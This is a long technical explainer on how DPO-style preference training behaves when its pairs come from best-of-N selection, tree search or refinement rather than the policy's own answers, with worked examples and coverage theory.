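# Preference training on search-generated data: the distribution mismatch and its fixes

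## How preference training works and how search enters its data

Preference training adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, so that it gives good answers more often. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or another model judged better. Developers often train in rounds, with new comparisons each time. Instead of using the model's direct answers, many now sample a batch of answers and keep the best one, search through a tree of reasoning steps, or have a model revise a failed draft. These methods take a good deal of computation and produce better examples than direct answering would, but the examples follow a different distribution from the model's own answers. How much harm this mismatch does, and which remedies are worthwhile, is not fully settled.

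A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each possible next token has a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, where the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the current policy given the prompt alone, and off-policy otherwise.

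Suppose, for example, that the policy has only four possible responses to some prompt, A, B, C and D, in rising order of quality. It gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25, just under 0.05 and one in a million. Its responses are usually poor, sometimes decent, and almost never excellent.

### From comparisons to a loss

Learning from comparisons requires a model of how judges make them, usually the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards are equal, the judge is equally likely to prefer either response. The judge prefers a response 73 percent of the time if its reward is one unit higher, and 95 percent of the time if it is three units higher. The probability depends only on the difference between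 the rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change it.

The aim of training is then a policy with high average reward that stays near a frozen starting model, the reference policy π_ref:

maximize  average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

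π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy therefore multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, and gives D roughly one in 87,000. With β = 0.1, a common setting, C gets 69 percent and D 31 percent. So the objective can in principle raise a one-in-a-million response to nearly a third of the output, but it can never raise a response whose reference probability is exactly zero.

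Before 2023 the standard route to this optimum was to fit a reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry difference. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

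loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference, against that of the rejected one.

The loss uses the probability of each response given x, regardless of whether the policy wrote that response from x, wrote it with a hint, or did not write it at all. At the start of a round, when the policy and reference are the same model, every pair contributes log 2, about 0.69, however improbable its responses are. The data distribution affects the loss only by determining which pairs are averaged and how often each appears.

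### Training in rounds

In the plain offline version of DPO described in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), the reference policy generates two responses independently, an annotator labels them, and training runs once on the fixed dataset. The iterative version first fits a preference model to those same comparisons. In each round, the current policy generates K responses to every prompt in a new batch, and the preference model picks the two for which it is most confident that one beats the other. Under Bradley–Terry, these are the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. DPO then updates the policy on these pairs. In the usual setup, described in *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026), the policy from round t becomes the reference for round t + 1.

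That last step loosens the constraint more than it may appear to, because the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total. If every round reached its optimum exactly and the reward stayed the same, T rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(T·r/β). Three rounds at β = 0.1 would then allow as much movement as one round at β = 0.033. Errors can also build up across rounds. Fu and Xue ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a tenth of the labels flipped, and quality peaked after the second round and fell in the third. Because the labels were deliberately made noisy, this suggests a risk in training repeatedly on bad labels, but it isn't clear evidence against repeated training itself.

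*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large-scale example. Meta ran six rounds of training and, for DPO, used mainly the latest batches of comparisons so that the data would more closely match the policy being trained. The match was still approximate because the two responses to each prompt came from different models.

Some of the apparent benefit of on-policy data may come from better labels. Zhang and colleagues gave offline and iterative DPO the same initial comparisons and the same small starting models, and the iterative version performed better. But a separate preference model was also more accurate on newly generated responses than the preferences implicit in a DPO-trained policy, so they doubt that fresh samples, the usual explanation, fully account for the success of iterative training.

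Other developers leave the policy out of data generation. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model Olmo 3 have a preferred response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The reasoning in *Olmo 3* (2025) is that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. A prominent open pipeline's use of off-policy pairs is some reason to doubt that they are inherently harmful.

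### Best-of-N selection

The simplest search procedure samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the best. To make a preference pair, developers usually keep the worst too. If the prompt asks for a polite note declining a dinner invitation, the model might write sixteen notes, and the warmest and the rudest would form the pair. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on a Russian-language model, describes using this method to build a dataset of 100,000 pairs, with sixteen completions per prompt scored by a reward model.

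The distribution of the winner has an exact form. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for the case in which no two responses tie in reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of n samples is no better than y exactly when all n samples are no better than y, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the case in which all of them are strictly worse gives

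probability that y wins = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

For best-of-4 in the running example, A is selected with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240, B with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.7⁴ = 0.574, C with about 0.185, and D with four in a million. The typical preferred response is now decent instead of poor, but D is still almost absent. The formula implies that selection multiplies the probability of any response by at most n, so very rare responses generally stay rare. Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the true value in the example is 0.46.

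Making pairs distorts the data a little further. In the example, all four samples are identical in about 24 percent of draws, which yield no pair. In the remaining pairs, A is never the preferred response, B is preferred in three-quarters of them, and C is preferred in the rest. Real models seldom write the same long answer twice, but a checker that returns only pass or fail often produces ties, so prompts on which every sample passes or every sample fails also yield no pairs.

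### Tree search

Tree search chooses between steps while a response is being generated, instead of waiting for complete responses. The common form is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo made famous. For a language model, each node of the tree is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next reasoning step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides an iteration into four phases. The search moves from the root to a promising leaf, adds new steps sampled from the model, completes the solution and evaluates it, and uses the result to update the estimated value of every step along the path.

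On the way down, the search picks the step with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits to the sibling steps) / (1 + visits to this step)

where Q is the step's estimated value so far, P is the probability that the policy gives it, and c is a constant. The second term favors steps that the policy finds likely, but it shrinks with every visit.

Suppose the policy is asked what twelve pens cost at three for €2. It begins with "each pen costs €2" with probability 0.9 and with "twelve pens make four groups of three" with probability 0.1. Let c = 1 and let all values start at zero. The wrong opening keeps leading to €24, so its value stays at zero. After nine visits its score is 0.9 × 3/10 = 0.27, while the unvisited opening scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. The search then tries the unvisited opening, reaches the correct answer of €8, and raises that opening's value to one. The next hundred visits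 all go to it. The policy generated every token in this tree, but the share of visits each opening receives no longer matches the policy's probabilities.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, turn such trees into DPO data. Their values combine the correctness of the final answer with the model's own confidence in each step. At every depth, the candidate step with the highest Q becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest Q becomes the rejected one, so a tree of depth T yields T pairs. In the pen example, the opening that the policy takes one time in ten is one of the two responses in the first pair. DPO then updates the policy, and the new policy builds the next trees. For MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model did poorly, Xie and colleagues also add ground-truth reasoning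 steps to the training data, which may not resemble anything the policy would write. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (2026) uses the same loop for models that handle images as well as text. It pairs searched solutions if their scores differ by a set margin, and the updated policy runs the next search.

### Refinement

A refiner improves an existing response. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version of this procedure. The model answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response. It is then instructed to critique its answer and, after that, to rewrite it. When it writes the revision, the model has the prompt, its first answer and the critique in its context.

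*SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines refinement with tree search to teach models to follow instructions. The paper gives the example of a request for a story that ends with "The devil is in the details". Two independent samples may be Little Red Riding Hood and Hansel and Gretel, so a comparison between them is mostly about plot. Revising a failed story can keep the plot and change the ending, so the pair isolates the error. In each round, an actor model answers the prompts, and a refiner model judges each answer by majority vote over several judgments. From each failed answer, the refiner builds a tree of revisions, judging each one, until it finds one that meets the instruction. The actor then trains on that revision paired with the original failure, with only the prompt as input.

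Suppose that, in the running example, a refiner returns D half of the time and otherwise returns an ordinary sample from the policy. It then outputs A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.35, 0.125, 0.025 and 0.50. This raises the probability of D by a factor of 500,000, and the KL divergence from the policy is 6.2, compared with 0.46 for best-of-4. Selection alone would require the best of roughly 693,000 samples to produce D half of the time.

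| Response | Policy | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 | Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.992 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.574 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.000006 | 0.025 |
| D | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | about 10⁻²⁴ | 0.50 |

### Where the mismatch comes from

These procedures depart from the policy for different reasons, which we call hidden context, selection and staleness. One dataset can have all three problems.

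Hidden context is information that the generator had but the policy will not have when it answers. In refinement, this is the draft and the critique; in other pipelines, it is a hint or a reference answer. Papers do not always count such data as off-policy. In *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, Zhao and Li (2025) have an external model compare a draft with a reference response and write a short hint about the error. The policy then answers again with the hint in its prompt. Zhao and Li call the resulting pairs strictly on-policy because the same model wrote both responses. But the preferred response is sampled from π(y | x, hint), while their loss scores it under π(y | x). In their derivation, the average gain in preference margin that they attribute to hints equals the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted distributions, so a stronger signal comes with a larger mismatch.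 They also add a loss term that pulls the two distributions together, which would be unnecessary if the preferred responses were sampled from π(y | x).

Research on self-distillation, in which a model with extra information in its context teaches the same model without it, has run into the same difficulty. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a reference solution in the context alters the model's behavior at every token, including tokens that were already correct. It also describes shortcuts that the student learns in training but that are unavailable at test time. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) varies what the teacher receives, from the final answer alone to an abstract hint to the solution of an unrelated problem. The unrelated solution is a useful control because it separates the effect of the information from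 the effect of any extra text. These methods do not train on preference pairs, so applying the lesson to DPO is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because in both cases the target depends on text that the trained model lacks.

Selection changes how often responses appear, even when the policy wrote every token from the prompt alone. Labeling doesn't cause this change. With two samples per prompt, both go into the pair, so A fills 70 percent of the places, just as it does in draws from the policy. With three or more samples, the middle ones drop out. A fills 62 percent of the places at N = 4, before any ties are removed, and about half at N = 16. The preferred side alone shifts much further, as the table shows. So although the sixteen completions in *T-pro 2.0* are on-policy, as its description says, the pairs chosen from them are not quite on-policy. The difference can affect results.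 *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares two ways of making DPO pairs from the same six completions per prompt, and in several cases pairing two random completions gave a better model than pairing the best with the worst.

Branching adds to the distribution mismatch because a search tree returns repeatedly to some prefixes and places rare steps alongside common ones. Xie and colleagues prove that their method reaches the optimal response if both responses in each pair come from the latest policy. Their algorithm takes the pairs from the search tree instead, so the theorem covers a similar procedure rather than the one they use.

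Staleness is how much the policy has changed since the samples were drawn. Within a DPO round, it starts at zero and grows with every update because the dataset stays fixed. Reinforcement learning systems that generate and train at the same time have to manage it constantly. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures it as the number of policy versions between the model that wrote a response and the model that trains on it, and separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag while a finished response waits in the queue. In its experiments, admitting older responses slowed early learning. The effect is probably similar in DPO, whose loss differs but whose data age in the same way.

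Drawing new samples each round fixes staleness but not the other problems. Write S(π) for the distribution that a search procedure produces when it runs on policy π. After a round of training turns π₀ into π₁, resampling replaces the old data from S(π₀) with data from S(π₁), but S(π₁) still differs from π₁. Suppose that a round of best-of-4 training went perfectly, so that π₁ matches the best-of-4 column of the table. A fresh best-of-4 draw from π₁ gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.003, 0.437 and 0.560. C is then three times as common among the preferred responses as in the policy's own answers, even though the data have no lag. The refiner, run on the same new policy, still returns D half of the time, while the policy itself returns it four times in a million. Best-of-N reproduces the policy only when all of the policy's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, in which case selection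 cannot raise the reward.

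## Theory: what the preference loss can learn from data the policy did not produce

A mismatch between the training data and the policy's own answers does not by itself change what DPO learns. With unlimited data, DPO produces the same model whether the responses come from the policy, a search tree or a refiner. This holds if each label depends only on the two responses and follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, some setting of the model's parameters gives the optimal policy, and the comparisons cover every response. Search pipelines make all of these conditions harder to meet.

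### The ideal case

Take one prompt, and let w(y, y′) be the share of the dataset that compares y with y′. The judge prefers y with probability p, and the policy's implicit rewards predict the same outcome with probability q:

p = σ( r(y) − r(y′) )

q = σ( β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] )

With unlimited data, the DPO loss is the sum over all pairs of

w(y, y′) · [ −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) ]

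The bracket is smallest when q = p, and w only scales it. A policy that achieves q = p on every pair therefore minimizes the whole sum, whatever the weights. For such a policy, β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y) plus a constant, so π(y) is again the optimum π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove a more general result in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Among the reward functions that the model can express, DPO finds the one whose predicted preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. If the model can express the true reward, these weights don't change which reward function DPO finds.

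The data need only a chain of comparisons that links all the responses, not every pair, because reward differences add up along the chain. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies this connectivity and the margin between the responses in a pair as the two factors that govern how efficiently a model learns from comparisons.

In the running example, the refiner returns D half of the time and the policy returns it one time in a million. If a Bradley–Terry judge labels the pairs, both datasets have the same DPO optimum, at which

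π(D)/π(A) = (0.000001/0.70) · exp( (r(D) − r(A))/β )

D becomes as probable as A only if its reward is higher by β · log 700,000, or about 13.5β. The actual difference is 3. With β = 1, D stays far rarer than A, even if it fills half of the training data. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 1.35, and D becomes much more common than A. DPO learns the size of the reward gap from how often D loses. The judge picks A over D about 5 percent of the time, which lets DPO distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 30.

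All of this holds for infinite data. In 100,000 pairs of direct samples for this prompt, D has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing even once, so training could hardly estimate its reward. The refiner produces thousands of examples of D, so in the ideal case search data help.

The data distribution also affects how fast training reaches the optimum. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze a model that stores a separate number for each response, with rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. They measure error as the gap between a true reward difference and the one the policy implies. If both responses come from a uniform distribution, the error converges linearly and is at most 0.588^T after T steps, or about 0.07 after five. A three-response example shows that uniform sampling can do no better than a constant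 factor per step. When they mix uniform pairs with pairs in which one response leans toward high reward and the other toward low reward, convergence becomes quadratic and the bound falls to 0.5^(2^T − 1), which is less than one in a billion after five steps.

A pair's gradient is roughly its error times the slope of σ at the true reward difference u, which is 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)). Pairs with a large reward difference in either direction therefore contribute too little. The mixture cancels this effect by sampling each pair in proportion to 2 + e^u + e^(−u). The true rewards are unknown, so a practical version uses the policy's own log-ratios instead and has the bound 0.611^(2^T − 1).

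Shi and colleagues interpret best-versus-worst selection as an approximation to the lopsided part of the mixture. This supports letting search choose the pairs, but only to a limited extent. Nobody can sample uniformly from a language model's possible responses, and when the policy does the sampling, D gets about a millionth of the gradient that A gets. In their experiments, the new sampler reached a win rate of 80.7 percent on a safety dataset after three rounds, against 78.3 percent for on-policy DPO, as scored by the same reward model that labeled the training pairs.

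### When the label records the search

Search pipelines often have no separate judge. Best-of-N selection uses the same scores to choose the responses and to label them, and a simple refinement pipeline automatically labels the revision as preferred. With such labels, the ideal case can fail to hold even if the model is perfectly flexible.

Let the preferred response come from a distribution π⁺ and the rejected one, independently, from π⁻. Among the pairs that contain both y and y′, the fraction in which y is the preferred one is

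π⁺(y)π⁻(y′) / [π⁺(y)π⁻(y′) + π⁺(y′)π⁻(y)] = σ( log[π⁺(y)/π⁻(y)] − log[π⁺(y′)/π⁻(y′)] )

This has the Bradley–Terry form, but with log[π⁺(y)/π⁻(y)] where the reward should be. The DPO optimum is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π⁺(y)/π⁻(y)]^(1/β)

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves the same general point without assuming Bradley–Terry preferences: DPO moves probability toward responses that appear more often as preferred than as rejected.

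If the refiner writes every preferred response in the running example and the reference policy writes every rejected one, the optimum at β = 1 is the refiner's distribution. D then gets half of the output, compared with one part in 87,000 when a judge labels the pairs. At β = 0.1, D gets nearly all of it. The calculation does not use the rewards, so the result would be the same if D were the worst of the four responses. Pipelines such as SPAR guard against this by keeping only revisions that a judge accepts, which ties the label to whether a response passes but not to how good it is. The Olmo 3 pairs have a similar structure, with preferred responses from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a small one. DPO on such pairs learns roughly the log-ratio of the two models, which is useful to the extent that the ratio tracks quality.

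The problem gets worse when both responses come from the same batch or tree, because the higher-scoring one always wins and p = 1. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a label is certain, the log-odds that minimize the loss are infinite. At β = 0.1, reducing a pair's loss to 0.01 requires the policy to change the two responses' probability ratio by a factor of about 10²⁰, and increasing the change further still lowers the loss. β normally sets how far the optimum lies from the reference, but when labels are certain it only affects how quickly the policy moves away from the reference.

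Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss with a finite target to reduce this kind of overfitting. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of IPO in which the target log-ratio margin is 1/(2β) when a pair's label is certain. For β = 0.1, the target is 5, which corresponds to a factor of about 150 without the logarithm.

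Tree search adds a subtler version of the problem. Suppose one reasoning step leads to a correct answer 60 percent of the time and its sibling 50 percent of the time. A search that estimates each step's value from 25 independent completions ranks the better step first about 76 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.2. With 400 completions each, it does so 99.8 percent of the time, and the log-odds are 6.1. The more thorough search makes DPO's target about five times as large, even though the steps are the same.

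Xie and colleagues soften their labels to allow for noise in the value estimates. If the preferred step received N⁺ visits and the rejected one N⁻, they assign the label a probability of N⁻/(N⁺ + N⁻) of being wrong. The optimal difference in implicit reward is then log(N⁺/N⁻). For the pen problem, 101 visits to the correct opening and 9 to the wrong one give a difference of 2.4. This makes the target finite, but it still depends on the search budget, because a longer search would send more visits to the correct opening.

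### When the preferences or the model do not fit

Honest labels from a separate judge may still not follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose judges prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third, each 73 percent of the time. Their ordering is consistent, but Bradley–Terry would require 88 percent for the last comparison. In log-odds, the preferences around the triangle add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of zero. Wills and colleagues square this sum, average it over random triples, and call the result triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when some reward function reproduces the preferences. Their bounds separate the error due to triangle-curl from the error due to a model that is too small, and a larger model reduces only the second.

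With such preferences, the inferred rewards depend on which pairs the dataset contains. A dataset without the last comparison implies a reward difference of 2 between the first and third responses, but the implied difference is close to 1 if the dataset consists mostly of that comparison.

For IPO, the sampler affects the trained policy even if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. In the formula that Chen and colleagues analyze, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals y's average win rate against the sampler's responses, divided by β, plus a constant. In the running example, replacing the policy's samples with the refiner's raises the difference in win rate between D and C from 0.10 to 0.17 and lowers the difference between C and A from 0.40 to 0.31. The first change illustrates their theorem that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling better responses more often makes the trained policy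 more concentrated. For some less regular preferences, the choice of sampler can put the best response at any rank except the last.

Chen and colleagues also study training in which each round's policy supplies the next round's data. With large updates and mostly on-policy sampling, the process can oscillate if the preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses if they are strongly ordered. They find similar behavior for DPO. Drawing pairs from the latest policy therefore does not guarantee stability.

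The model can be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters fits the true preferences. Gopalan and colleagues give a small example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. The judge follows Bradley–Terry, and the data are unlimited.

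With β = 2 and equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO raises the probability of the best response to 41 percent and the average reward to 2.08. If almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO increases θ to fit them. Because the model has only one parameter, this lowers the probability of the best response to 19 percent and the average reward to 1.88. The two cases have the same judge and rewards, and differ only in the number of comparisons of each kind, which a search procedure changes.

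A real language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so some misfit is almost certain. How much this matters is an open question that a one-parameter example can't settle. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted rewards aren't limited to those the model can express. It matched held-out human preferences more often than DPO did. Importance weights might also help because they change the effective pair counts directly.

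### Coverage

The remaining assumption is that the comparisons cover every response. Language models seem to satisfy it automatically, because the softmax function that produces token probabilities never outputs an exact zero. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, among responses in the data, the DPO minimizer gives positive probability to exactly those that the reference policy can produce, which for a softmax model is all of them.

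But this full support is only nominal. If the tokens of a 200-token answer have a typical probability of one half, the model writes that answer about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, and no dataset of direct samples will contain it. For finite data, the useful quantity is coverage, the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy of interest to its probability in the data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two coverage conditions, assuming the data come from the reference policy. Global coverage requires π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) to be below some constant C for every policy π. Since π could put all its probability on the reference's rarest response, C must be at least one million in the running example. Coverage within a KL ball requires the same bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is below a set limit.

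Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, of which the reference produces only two. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly but underestimates each by 0.01. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), and the missing 9.5 percent goes to the third response. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, although the implicit rewards are accurate wherever there are data.

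A softmax reference would give the third response a tiny probability instead of zero, which makes the divergence finite but offers little protection. If the reference probability is one in a million and the true reward is zero, the implicit reward of the third response is wrong by about 1.1, but that error has a weight of only one in a million in the average, so the policy still looks accurate. The counterexample proves only that such a policy is consistent with accurate learning on the data. Gopalan and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return it.

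Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO. If DPO's implicit rewards have mean squared error e on the data, its policy falls short of the optimum by at most order C · √e. Online reinforcement learning instead fits a bounded reward model to the same offline comparisons and trains on samples from the current policy. Because it measures the KL penalty on those samples, the penalty reflects any shift in probability to new responses. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, where R bounds the learned reward, so the data only needs to cover policies within that divergence of the reference.

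The separation is real, but the difference can be small. With rewards of up to 3 and β = 0.1, the ball has a radius of 60. In the running example, every policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 13.8, so the ball contains every policy and the two conditions are the same. At β = 1 the radius is 6, and the local constant is still about 480,000. Song and colleagues note that a bounded KL divergence allows very large ratios for individual responses. They leave iterative DPO to future work, so their separation does not show that on-policy preference pairs would fix DPO.

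The method they derive, HyPO, keeps the offline preference pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled samples from the current policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49, both in the direction the theory predicts. HyPO could also be used with search data, because the new samples need no labels.

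### How search changes coverage

Search data does not have to follow the reference distribution, and this can improve coverage. A convenient measure of coverage takes responses from a target policy and averages the ratio of each response's probability under that policy to its probability under the data distribution. The average equals one when the two distributions match.

| Target policy | Data from the policy | Data from the refiner |
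|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Best of 4 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 94,000 | 19 |

The refiner returns an ordinary policy sample half of the time, so it can at most double the coefficient for any target. For the last target, which gives D almost a third of the output, it reduces the coefficient by a factor of nearly 5,000. This reduction is the best theoretical argument for training on refined responses, but it depends on keeping the refiner's failures in the data. If the refiner always succeeded and the pipeline used only its output, A, B and C would disappear from the data, and all four coefficients would be infinite.

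Counting exact responses may also be too strict, because models generalize. Song and colleagues give an example with a linear model in which the second response's features lie halfway between those of the first and the third. The data compare only the second and third. If training moves the log-ratio between them by 1 in favor of the second, the probability of the unseen first response rises from 33 to 67 percent, while that of the preferred second response falls from 33 to 24 percent. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) allows for this kind of generalization. It measures coverage by how far two reward functions can disagree about a response if they nearly agree on the data. A response that never appears in the data can therefore count as covered if the model treats it like ones that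 do.

### Guarantees that need only one policy covered

Global coverage is unrealistic for language models. A weaker condition, single-policy concentrability, requires only that the data cover one good policy. An algorithm can take advantage of this condition by assuming the worst about responses on which it has little data, an approach called pessimism.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) gets this behavior from a one-line change to DPO, called χPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), χPO uses z + log z. The extra term adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalizes large ratios much more than KL does. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a reference probability by as much as exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is on the order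 of 1 + R/β. For R = 3 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 10¹³ and 31.

After tuning β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model can express, δ is the allowed probability of failure, V bounds the implicit reward differences, and C is the coefficient from the table for the comparison policy. The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the largest coefficient of any policy the model can express. Huang and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a model class that contains the optimum of the new objective, and pairs drawn from the reference policy. The best β depends on C, which is unknown in practice. β can be chosen without knowing C, but the bound is then proportional to C instead of √C. They prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee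 for general preferences, so the Bradley–Terry assumption is essential.

χPO's drawback as a remedy for search data is that it can suppress good responses that the reference rarely produces. In the running example at β = 0.1, its optimum gives B 49 percent, C 51 percent and D about 20 in a million, whereas the DPO optimum gives D 31 percent. Keeping D this rare is sensible if the data come from the policy, because they contain almost no evidence about D. If the data come from the refiner, they contain ample evidence that D is good, but χPO still keeps it rare because the penalty depends on D's probability under the reference, not on how often D appears in the data. Using the refiner as the reference would fix this in principle, but it would require the total probability that the refiner produces a given response over all possible drafts and critiques, which is hard to compute.

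Several papers from 2026 establish how much data single-policy coverage requires. They study bandits, in which a learner picks one action for each context and sees a numeric reward, much as a model picks a response to a prompt. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a method that subtracts from each action's average reward a penalty that shrinks as the action's count grows, then applies the usual exponential formula. With S contexts, A actions and n samples, the shortfall is about SAC/(βn) when the KL penalty is strong and √(SAC/n) when it is weak. C is now the largest ratio of an action's probability under the optimal policy to its probability in the data. Matching lower bounds show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

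These results support the idea that covering one good policy is enough, but they don't give usable numbers for language models, since A would be the number of possible responses. Ji and colleagues also assume that the data come from the reference policy. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) drop that assumption and study multi-step decisions, which are closer to search data. They point out that coverage of the optimum is automatically finite when the data come from the reference. Otherwise, the data policy must be able to take every action the reference can take at every state the optimal policy visits. A tree search that prunes branches outright can violate this condition.

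Hao and colleagues prove fast learning both with and without pessimism, but the guarantee without pessimism contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), where H is the number of steps. With β = 0.1 and ten steps, this factor is exp(1,100). Pessimism removes it, but DPO does not include pessimism, so these guarantees do not carry over to DPO.

### Sampling from the latest policy

Xie and colleagues give the theoretical argument that comes closest to a tree-search pipeline. They assume one optimal response and n suboptimal ones. Each round draws two different responses, the optimal response wins every comparison that includes it, and training brings the loss on every pair drawn so far to exactly zero.

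Their Theorem 3.1 covers the case where a fixed sampler gives some suboptimal response a probability of at most ε, while the current policy at some point gives it a probability of at least c. With probability at least 1 − 2εM over M rounds, there is a zero-loss policy that gives the optimal response a probability of at most 1 − c. For ε = 0.0001 and M = 1,000, this happens with at least 80 percent probability. The proof uses the fact that the DPO loss for a pair reaches zero once the rejected response has zero probability. If the suboptimal response never appears in a pair, the loss does not lower its probability.

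Theorem 3.2 replaces the fixed sampler with the latest policy. Each round permanently eliminates one suboptimal response, because a response with zero probability can't be drawn again. After more than n + 1 rounds, only the optimal response remains. In the running example, the first round might eliminate A and the second B. Only C and D are then left, and each pair must contain two different responses, so the third round has to compare them, even though D's initial probability was one in a million.

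That last step shows that the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. A real policy's probabilities never reach exactly zero, and it would go on sampling C almost every time. A language model also has an enormous number of suboptimal responses. Both theorems also need noise-free labels, for which DPO has no finite optimum and β has no effect on the limit. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, a flexible model and unlimited data, a fixed sampler that reaches every response finds the right policy, as in the ideal case. Theorem 3.1 is most useful as a warning that the pairs need to include the responses the policy often gives.

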